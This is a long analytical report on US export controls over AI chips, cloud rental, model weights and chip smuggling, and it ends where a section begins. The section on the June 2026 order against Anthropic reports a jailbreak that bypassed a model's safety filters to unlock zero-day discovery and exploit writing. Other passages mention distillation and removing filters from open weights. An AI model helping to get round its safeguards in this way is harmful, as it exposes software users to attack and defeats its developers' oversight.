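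Miller & Chevalier (2026), a law firm, counts 82 additions in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October. There was one removal that year, in November. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reports that removal and says that BIS allowed Arrow Electronics, an American distributor with listed units in China, to resume normal business ten days after the company took action. A large American company with a narrow problem to fix is better placed to get restrictions lifted than a Chinese laboratory listed for doing research for the army.

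### What happened to the AI companies on the list

BIS listed Huawei and 68 of its affiliates in May 2019, after US prosecutors had charged the company with evading sanctions on Iran. At first the listing had a limited effect on Huawei's chip supply, because TSMC made the chips in Taiwan with too little American content for the EAR to apply. In 2020 BIS created the footnote 1 rule and then widened it, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September. Huawei's annual reports show revenue falling by 29 per cent, from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, before recovering to 862 billion in 2024. Part of the fall came from the sale of its budget phone brand, Honor, but Huawei sold Honor because it could no longer get enough parts.

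In October 2019, BIS added SenseTime and Megvii, which develop facial recognition software, to the list with 26 other Chinese companies and police bodies. BIS said they had taken part in the repression and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Megvii let its application to sell shares in Hong Kong lapse, while SenseTime completed a share sale there in December 2021. A ban on American supplies threatened the two companies less directly than it threatened Huawei, because neither sold hardware that depended on a single foreign factory, as Huawei's phones did.

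BIS added Inspur Group, one of the world's largest server makers, to the Entity List in March 2023, accusing it of acquiring American goods to support China's military modernisation. Six of its subsidiaries stayed off the list until March 2025, when BIS added them in a batch of 82 parties, most of them in China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, says the batch's aims included limiting China's ability to build high-performance computers for military use.

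Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, was among the firms that BIS added to the Entity List in January 2025. BIS said Zhipu's AI research contributed to China's military modernisation. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would have little effect on its business. It sold shares in Hong Kong a year later and released an image model trained on Huawei chips. Its experience is weak evidence that listing is harmless, because the country-wide chip rules had already cut it off from Nvidia's best products. The listing added restrictions on the less advanced products it could still buy from America.

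BIS then added no names between October 2025 and November 2026. Koren and Spicher (2026) calculate in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* that it had made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. It resumed on 23 November 2026 by listing Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*.

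BIS based these listings on a "significant risk" of diverting advanced chips. It did not assert that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues. Megaspeed maintained that its business was lawful.

Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and a month later Nvidia put the company on its own "no sell" list. The formal listing came 17 months after that. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the listing followed public complaints from Treasury Secretary Bessent and members of Congress. By then Nvidia, Megaspeed's most important supplier, had already stopped selling to it, and the chip rule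 of 19 November had just imposed a licence requirement on Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The listing also covers other suppliers and less advanced goods, and it will remain if BIS relaxes the rules for those countries.

### The trouble with a list of names

Companies can change their names more easily than a government can revise a list. Koren and Spicher describe Tenco Technology Company, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. The company had adopted a new name by 2022 and added other, seemingly unrelated names in 2024. BIS had to amend the entry each time.

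Subsidiaries are a bigger problem because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has traditionally treated a separately incorporated subsidiary as a different company from its listed parent. SenseTime relied on this in its 2021 share prospectus, telling investors that the restrictions applied to its Beijing company and not to the rest of the group. When BIS listed the chip designer Sophgo in January 2025, it named 14 companies in China and two in Singapore, but the listing would not have covered a new subsidiary.

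The law does limit these tricks. A supplier still needs a licence if it knows that an unlisted subsidiary will pass the goods to its listed parent, because the parent is then the end user. BIS can also list an address without naming a company, so that the restrictions apply to every business using it. This helps when a dozen shell companies share an office in Hong Kong, but does little against a company that rents its own office.

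In September 2025 BIS tried a more general solution, an affiliates rule that automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties held at least 50 per cent. The Treasury already used a similar test for financial sanctions. Exporters had to add up the stakes of all listed owners, so the restrictions applied to a business if one listed company held 30 per cent and another held 25 per cent.

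The restrictions also passed down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owned half of a second company, which owned half of a third, the rule covered the third company too. The listed company's indirect stake in it was only 25 per cent, but the second company was itself restricted and owned half of it. An affiliate covered this way could ask BIS to exclude it from its owner's entry.

BIS announced the rule as a way of "closing the loopholes". Most of the restrictions took effect immediately, with exceptions for up to 60 days. Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that the rule covered 20,000 additional companies in China alone. Exporters had to identify those companies themselves, often from incomplete ownership records, and a mistake could put them in breach of the law. A listed parent could take a subsidiary outside the rule by cutting its stake to 49 per cent, and the rule did not cover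 a new company with no listed owner.

China retaliated, and after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, the United States suspended the rule for a year from 10 November. BIS has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. China also extended its suspension of some of its own list measures by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

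As of early December 2026, the affiliates rule is suspended. Suppliers do not need a licence to sell to an unlisted subsidiary merely because a listed company owns it. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will take effect again in January. BIS may also change it, since it plans to consider the public comments in later rulemaking.

The suspension matters less for advanced AI chips than for other goods, because the chip rules already cover the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. But an unlisted subsidiary can receive ordinary processors, test equipment and software that its listed parent could not.

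Koren and Spicher argue that a list that stops growing becomes less useful, because procurement networks keep moving to new intermediaries. They also find that six of the seven US export enforcement actions in 2026, up to late June, arose from Entity List violations. The list is therefore important to enforcement even though it is always somewhat out of date. The argument for the affiliates rule is that it would update coverage without a new vote for each subsidiary, though critics can object that a rule affecting thousands of companies is much more likely to provoke retaliation than another batch of 30 names.

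### Other lists and the is-informed letter

News reports call several American lists "blacklists", although their legal effects are very different.

The **Unverified List** covers foreign parties whose reliability BIS has been unable to confirm. An exporter to a listed party cannot use licence exceptions, and must get a signed statement from the buyer before shipping goods that need no licence. This lets BIS put pressure on a company without accusing it of anything. The company can get off the list by allowing BIS to complete a successful check. If its government keeps blocking the check, the committee can move the company to the Entity List. Yangtze Memory, a Chinese chipmaker, went from the Unverified List to the Entity List within about ten weeks in late 2022.

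The Pentagon's **1260H list**, named after a section of a 2021 defence law, identifies "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The Department of Defense (2026) published a new version in June. The list directly restricts public purchasing, not exports. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing new contracts with listed companies, and a ban on buying their products through other suppliers takes effect a year later. Alibaba and Baidu reject the label. Liu (2026), in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*, reports that Chinese technology companies also fear damage to their reputations and tougher sanctions later.

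**Investment restrictions** limit funding, which the Entity List does not cover. One Treasury list bars Americans from buying the publicly traded securities of certain Chinese companies. The Treasury added SenseTime to it in December 2021, as the company was selling shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and completed it before the end of the month. A newer Treasury programme, in force since January 2025, bans some American investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology and requires investors to report others. It applies to types of business, so it can cover a start-up that officials don't yet know about.

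The **is-informed letter** is the fastest of these tools. BIS tells a specific exporter that a particular sale, product or customer now requires a licence. It can give the notice orally if a signed letter follows within two working days. Section 744.11 lets BIS send such a letter when it suspects that a buyer is a front for a listed company, or when it has grounds to list the buyer but has not yet listed it. Other sections give it similar powers over particular end uses. In August 2022, BIS used letters to stop Nvidia's sales of its best chips to China, six weeks before it published a rule. It sent a letter to Anthropic in June 2026.

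A letter can stay private, so the buyer may not learn why its order is delayed. It also binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor without a letter can lawfully make the same sale. That is unfair to the recipient and leaves the buyer with another source. BIS can solve this problem by writing to every plausible supplier, but at that point publishing a rule would work just as well.

### Measuring the damage

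Describing what happened to Huawei after its listing is easier than working out how much of it the listing caused. Economists usually estimate such effects with a "difference-in-differences" design. They compare the change at listed companies with the change at similar unlisted ones over the same period, and attribute the gap to the listing. If revenue grows by 4 per cent at listed companies and 10 per cent at unlisted ones, the estimated effect is a 6-percentage-point reduction in revenue growth.

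The best-known evidence of this kind comes from *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), which used data on supply relationships to study American suppliers whose Chinese customers had been put on export control lists. These suppliers became more likely to end their relationships with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not target. There was no evidence that they replaced these customers with new partners at home or in friendly countries. After the controls, their shares did worse than expected, losing about $130 billion in combined market value, and bank lending to them, their profitability and their employment declined. The $130 billion is investors' estimate of future losses, which may prove too high or too low.

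This finding also complicates any study of the Chinese companies. If American suppliers also drop unlisted Chinese customers, the comparison group suffers some of the same harm, and the estimated effect of listing will be too small. The estimate can also be too large, for example if an unlisted server maker picks up a listed rival's lost orders, which makes the rival's decline look worse by comparison.

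The larger difficulty is that the committee looks for technologically ambitious companies with military or police customers, and many of these would probably have increased their research spending and filed more patents anyway. A rise in patents after listing may therefore reflect which companies get listed rather than the effect of listing. Chinese authorities also have reason to support companies that the United States singles out, so the measured result combines the harm from the listing with the help that followed it. Nvidia also stopped selling to Megaspeed well before the formal listing, so a study that used November 2026 as its starting point would include some of the damage in its baseline.

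Measuring research spending as a share of revenue can misleadingly suggest that a firm invested much more in response to the controls. Huawei's share rose from 15.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.4 per cent in 2021 because its revenue fell, while the amount it spent hardly changed, at about 142 billion yuan in each year.

The companies that the committee approved for listing in 2025 and the administration then spared may now be a better comparison group. They met the same standard as the listed companies, and the administration spared them for diplomatic reasons that had little to do with their individual prospects. However, researchers would need the companies' names, and apart from DeepSeek and CXMT, most of the names are not public. Suppliers who heard rumours of a listing may also have already started avoiding these companies.

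## Can controls reach rented computing and AI models?

A company in Shanghai that cannot buy an Nvidia H100 may still be able to rent one by the hour from a data centre in Malaysia, uploading its training data over the internet. Using someone else's AI model is even simpler, because a customer almost anywhere can type a question and get an answer from a server in Virginia. In both cases only data cross a border, but US export law developed around trade in goods.

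### Why renting was not an export

BIS sided with the cloud industry in three advisory opinions, letters explaining how the rules apply to a particular set of facts. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes all three in its guide *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). In 2009 BIS decided that a company renting out computing capacity is not the exporter of what its customers produce with it. In 2011 it concluded that the provider therefore needs no licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data. In 2014 it added that letting people use software in the cloud without downloading it is not an export of that software.

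Under these opinions, an engineer in Brazil can use a design program on an American server without anyone exporting the program. If the engineer designs a controlled missile part and downloads the drawing, that may well be an export, but the customer is responsible for it, not the cloud company. Latham & Watkins stress that the opinions are fact-specific and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules. Even so, the opinions allowed online software companies to grow without treating each customer's login as a possible export.

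BIS did not change this position when it restricted AI chips in October 2022. From late 2023, the licence requirement based on a buyer's headquarters stopped Chinese companies from buying the chips through foreign subsidiaries. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that this requirement still existed. Exporters had asked whether it had lapsed, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved part of it to a different section of the regulations and BIS had then stopped enforcing that rule. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company still needed a licence to buy H100s, but it could rent them from a nearby data centre.

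Members of Congress proposed to close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed a first version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a second version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would still have to write the restrictions. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still pending at the end of June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

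Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate's companion bill, justified it by saying that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone remotely trains an AI model on American chips. His statement casts doubt on the Commerce Department's authority to regulate remote access, which it did twice in 2026 without waiting for the bill.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Section 744.24 of the EAR, in force since 19 November 2026, is the more careful of the two attempts. It is an end-use control on the chip. Shipping a chip to a foreign data centre is plainly an export, so BIS did not have to call the rental one. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. BIS (2026) described the purpose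 as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments.

As with direct purchases, the controls depend on where the customer is headquartered, so they cover a Norwegian data centre that rents a large cluster to Alibaba's Frankfurt subsidiary.

The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on remote use without entirely overturning it. The rule appears to leave a gap within the United States, because it is triggered by exports and foreign transfers. A chip that an American company buys for a data centre in Virginia is never exported, so the rule does not obviously apply to it.

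"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. With the H100's TPP of 15,832, the limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H100s or H200s without a licence. Fewer of Nvidia's newer chips are needed to reach the limit. It takes about 300 B200s, which are each roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100, or about 215 B300s.

A developer just under the limit could repeat a leading Chinese training run of two years ago, but would struggle to keep up with competitors who have tens of thousands of chips. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. The H800 is about as fast as the H100 by this measure, so 757 H100s could do the same work in roughly five months.

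Law firms differ in how they describe counting the computing power a site provides to Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster refers to power provided to "companies", which suggests adding all the customers together, while Wiley refers to "an entity", which suggests counting each one separately. If a data centre has ten Chinese customers renting 100 H100s each, the first reading gives a total of 1,000 H100s and the second gives 100 per customer. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how the counting works, which they can do until 19 January 2027.

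BIS also counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance work and replicate data as one system. If an operator links 500 H100s in Johor with 500 in Singapore, all serving Tencent, it is over the limit, but if the two sites are unconnected, each is under it. This makes some technical sense, because chips training a model must constantly exchange results, so chips scattered among unconnected sites are of little use for a large training run. Running a finished model is much easier to split up, because different sites can answer different users. The rule should therefore hinder training more than everyday use, which fits the aim, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), of making it harder for companies from countries of concern to "train advanced SI models" on American chips.

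The control also applies after the chips are delivered. Suppose an operator in Thailand bought 2,000 H100s to serve Japanese customers and later wants to rent them to ByteDance. The operator needs a licence even though the chips stay in the same racks, because the EAR treat a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a "transfer". This is true even if the current owner took no part in the original sale. This is the closest BIS comes to regulating the rental itself.

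Data centres that already provided significant computing power to such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS may have no clear case against an operator that acquired its chips lawfully and rented them out while BIS's own opinions allowed it, although Morrison Foerster note that the rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legality of some earlier arrangements. But data centres need new chips every few years, and BIS can threaten to withhold them.

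Enforcement depends on what suppliers and operators know about their customers. BIS expects "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership, but a customer could be a new company in Dubai with an undisclosed Chinese backer. The exemption for commercial recommender systems is also hard to enforce. It applies only to access used exclusively for that purpose and requires reports, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Chips that rank videos can train a language model at other times, and the reports are a weak check because the company that benefits from the exemption writes them.

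### How much do Chinese companies rent?

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese companies can use abroad. The most detailed public estimate, from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, is about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The measure divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. The central estimate is more than a third of all the computing power that the article attributes to China, and exceeds the 904,000 H100-equivalents it attributes to Chinese-made chips.

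The estimate starts with clusters that Chinese companies have reportedly built or leased overseas. The largest uncertainty among these is a ByteDance and Oracle project in Johor, Malaysia. The estimate then adds projects by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, along with allowances for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia based on tender documents and news reports. Finally, it applies a multiplier for undiscovered arrangements. A simulation repeatedly drew a random value for each of these from its plausible range and calculated the total. The median total was 1,026,000.

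The multiplier is the weakest part because there is little evidence for estimating undiscovered rentals. The author asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their capacity serves firms headquartered in China, and none would say. A companion article estimated China's total from how much computing power Chinese models need, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This agreement supports the total but not the rental figure, which could be much too high if another component is too low.

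ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader objected that Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle. The objection is persuasive, because during training the chips mainly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so the distance to the engineers in Beijing hardly matters.

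If the central figure is right, Chinese companies rent about 1,350 times as much computing as a single data centre can provide without a licence. Much of this computing appears to be in a few large Southeast Asian clusters, which the November rule can reach fairly easily. ByteDance may be able to exempt some of its share, since its main business is recommending videos. The rule is also likely to produce better estimates of how much is rented, because operators will have to apply for licences or file reports on arrangements they have so far kept private.

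### The control on model weights

A developer can also give foreigners the model itself by sending them its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, was the first attempt to put weights on the control list. It created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of "closed-weight" models, which the public can't download, if the models were trained with at least 10^26 operations.

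BIS never enforced it. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) reports that the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but that most of its requirements did not apply until 15 May. On 13 May the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The entry remained in the regulations until the November 2026 rule formally removed it.

4E091 was a fairly conventional legal control. It treated model weights much like the blueprint of a jet engine, so copying them to a server in another country counted as an export. It did not restrict foreign customers who queried the model without seeing its weights. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a letter to target those customers.

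### The order against Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI developers on releasing their most capable models. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5. It had the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5, a model available only to selected organisations, but had more safety filters for general use.

Then, according to press reports that Mayer Brown summarise, an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards. Users could then reach the model's full cybersecurity abilities, which included finding "zero-day" flaws, which a software maker does not yet know about, and writing code to exploit them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that officials asked Anthropic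 to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered a customer in Canada, a German student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees in California. Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

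Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and one of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Over 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5, but Fable remained unavailable. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

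The standoff ended on 30 June, when Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and would assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

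The government acted out of concern that hostile actors could use a jailbroken model to attack computer systems. Fable was already in public use, so waiting for a formal rule would have left the flaw open for weeks or months. Anthropic objected that the vulnerabilities were minor and common to other AI models. If so, the order did little for security, because an attacker could switch to a competitor's model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) adds that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. Some observers suspected a link to an earlier dispute, in which the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models.

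It is unclear from the public evidence how serious the flaw was. The commitments Anthropic announced mostly concern how it will test and release later models, which suggests that the government wanted earlier access to new models at least as much as a fix for this one. The letter worked very well for that purpose, because a company preparing to go public could hardly leave its best products offline while the courts considered the matter.

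### Was it an export?

BIS had often sent is-informed letters about chip sales to particular customers, but applying one to every foreigner worldwide was unprecedented, according to Just Security. The letter also works only if the models are items BIS can control and letting someone use them counts as exporting them.

Inside the United States, the EAR treats "releasing" controlled technology or source code to a foreigner as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An American engineer who gives a Chinese colleague in Texas the plans for a controlled machine has legally exported them to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is quite different, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that the mere possibility of seeing technology does not count as a release. For customers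 abroad, the 2014 opinion on cloud software supports the same conclusion, and BIS still had all three opinions on its website when it sent the letter.

Commerce's best reply is probably that enough answers from a model eventually amount to a release of its technology, because they allow distillation. By sending a model a vast number of questions and training a new model on the answers, a competitor can copy some of its abilities. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from "object code", the version of a program that a computer runs, but the EAR expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

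The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another theory, that a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. If a model gives a foreign user detailed instructions for making a controlled missile part, those instructions might qualify, and the developer has clearly released them. This is a more natural reading of the law, but it would support a much narrower order. Commerce restricted the models as a whole, including their help with recipes and homework, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone make.

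The order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's own staff. An employee who works directly with the weights has access to the technology, and this is probably a release, according to Harvard Law Review. Yet these employees were among the first people Commerce exempted from the Mythos restrictions.

Even if access is an export, Commerce needed a legal power to require a licence for it, and it cited two. The first, § 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis. But a provision about the intelligence services of a few countries is a strange basis for an order that also cuts off civilians in countries such as Norway. Commerce could answer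 that a ban limited to certain countries would fail because a Russian officer can easily pose as a Norwegian customer online, but that argument would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost anything sold over the internet.

The second power fits better. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It is not limited to particular countries, and it specifically mentions informing a person that a licence is required, so Commerce can use a letter. But it applies only to technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process. It also covers only the export, re-export or transfer of the technology, so the question is again whether answering a prompt is any of these.

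The legal case against the order looks stronger than the case for it, at least for ordinary users. The Remote Access Security Act strengthens the case against it, because Congress would hardly need to give BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it. This inference is not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt. Other legal routes have their own problems. The Treasury's sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the statute behind them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

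A challenger still faces obstacles because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary law on court review of government agencies. Showing that a decision was unreasonable is usually not enough, so the challenger has to argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, took this approach in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, which it filed in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and forbid its enforcement, arguing that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority and that the model's outputs are informational materials.

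Commerce relaxed the controls a week later, before the court had ruled, so the government can now argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion can answer that Commerce could send a similar letter at any time, and that an 18-day dispute will always end before a court can rule on it. Without a ruling, the government can still use the theory that access is an export. Mayer Brown warn that a broad version of it could cover any company offering AI over the internet, particularly one that sells tools for finding software flaws.

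Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly option, in which BIS could publish a control under 0Y521, the EAR's temporary category for new technologies, with technical criteria that apply to every developer. Companies would then know in advance which models were affected. Publishing criteria would not by itself make remote access an export, so BIS would probably still need the Remote Access Security Act to apply the control to users who never receive the weights.

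### Weights that anyone can download

Anthropic could shut down Fable because the model ran on computers the company controlled. Users had accounts but no copies of the model, so Anthropic could end everyone's access at once. An order of this kind cannot work on a model whose weights the developer has published.

A model's weights are an ordinary computer file. With a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, the file takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Within hours of publication, copies may be on servers and private machines in dozens of countries. The government could order an American developer to remove its own copy, but the order would not bind a university in Brazil that had already downloaded the file. Users also modify published models and release them under new names, so a search for the original file would miss many of the modified versions. Users can remove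 safety filters by training the model a little further, and the developer cannot see what they do with it.

Current law also does little to control open weights. Section 734.7 of the EAR generally excludes software that has been made available to the public, and 4E091 as written did not cover open weights. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have claimed this exclusion for Fable because so many people used it, but the argument is much stronger for a file that anyone may copy. BIS could try to require a licence before an American developer publishes its next model, but that would raise free-speech objections. It has no comparable power over a Chinese developer that publishes weights trained on Chinese chips.

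A developer in China can download an American open-weight model for free, but still has to buy, rent or smuggle the hardware to run it. A trillion-parameter model needs a server with several advanced chips to answer even one user at a reasonable speed, and many such servers to answer millions.

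## How much gets past the controls, and can enforcement catch it?

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip legally or rent one abroad may be able to get one from a smuggler. Chinese law does not forbid reselling chips under US export controls, so dealers in China advertise them openly. Those who divert the chips from legal supply chains do break US law, and they use shell companies and false paperwork to hide it. Nobody has a full count, so researchers estimate the total from court documents, news reports, online listings and customs records.

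### From known cases to a total

The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the supply of AI chips. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) concludes, with 90 per cent confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the computing power in China and 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

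Epoch combined two estimates. One looks at where chips leave the legal supply chain, using allegations from indictments and investigative journalism that cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of this. Prosecutors accuse people at Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting servers containing about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Another 111,000 H100-equivalents appear to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company. This is inferred from a gap in chip counts, since Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites.

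Epoch then adjusts the total in both directions. It lowers it because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. It counts between half and all of the alleged Supermicro servers, and anything from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips, then takes off roughly another 20 per cent for inaccurate reporting. It raises the total because most smuggling probably goes unnoticed. Its central assumption is that the known cases make up 25 per cent of all diversion. A rough version of the calculation, using the middle of each range, looks like this:

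(141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 612,000

Epoch's own simulation gives a median of 530,000. The estimate depends far more on the detection rate than on anything else. Epoch thinks the rate could be between 10 and 80 per cent. In the rough version of the calculation, a 10 per cent rate gives a total of 1.53 million and an 80 per cent rate gives 191,000. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch borrowed from research on the detection of tax evasion (about 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent).

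The other estimate starts with the dealers inside China. Reporters for two American newspapers found 70 to 100 of them in 2024. Epoch assumed there were 38 to 150 that year and 20 to 200 in 2025, each generally selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added about a fifth for chips that bypass the dealers. This gives a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Averaging the two estimates produces a narrower range than either has alone. The narrower range is justified only if their errors are independent, but both rely partly on the same news reports. If a broker exaggerated a deal to a journalist, both estimates are too high.

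A later indictment also casts doubt on Epoch's list of cases. Epoch treated the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases as separate because they seemed to involve different buyers and suppliers. On 8 December 2026, however, prosecutors alleged that the defendants in the Supermicro case had diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). The chips in those servers may not be the ones missing from Megaspeed's data centres, but if they are, Epoch counted them twice. A complete overlap would cut its list from 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000. The final estimate would fall by more, because it counts each known chip as about four.

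The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy in bulk from server makers and send some of the chips on to China. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed to hold implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable.

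Epoch compares its results with those of CNAS and with a 2025 projection by ChinaTalk:

| Year | Source | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |

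The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch also took its range for dealers' sales from CNAS. Comparing years is more useful. Epoch estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds in 2025, but the computing power they supplied tripled because smugglers switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

Customs records provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the gap well, because an exporter breaking American law has a reason to give Malaysian customs a false destination, but the importer has little reason to deceive Chinese customs about goods that are legal in China. The gap could also have innocent explanations.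 For example, if a Malaysian-built server reaches China through a dealer in Singapore, China may record it as coming from Malaysia while Malaysia records a sale to Singapore. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, which is plausible for one major route if Epoch's median is about right.

### The cases on the public record

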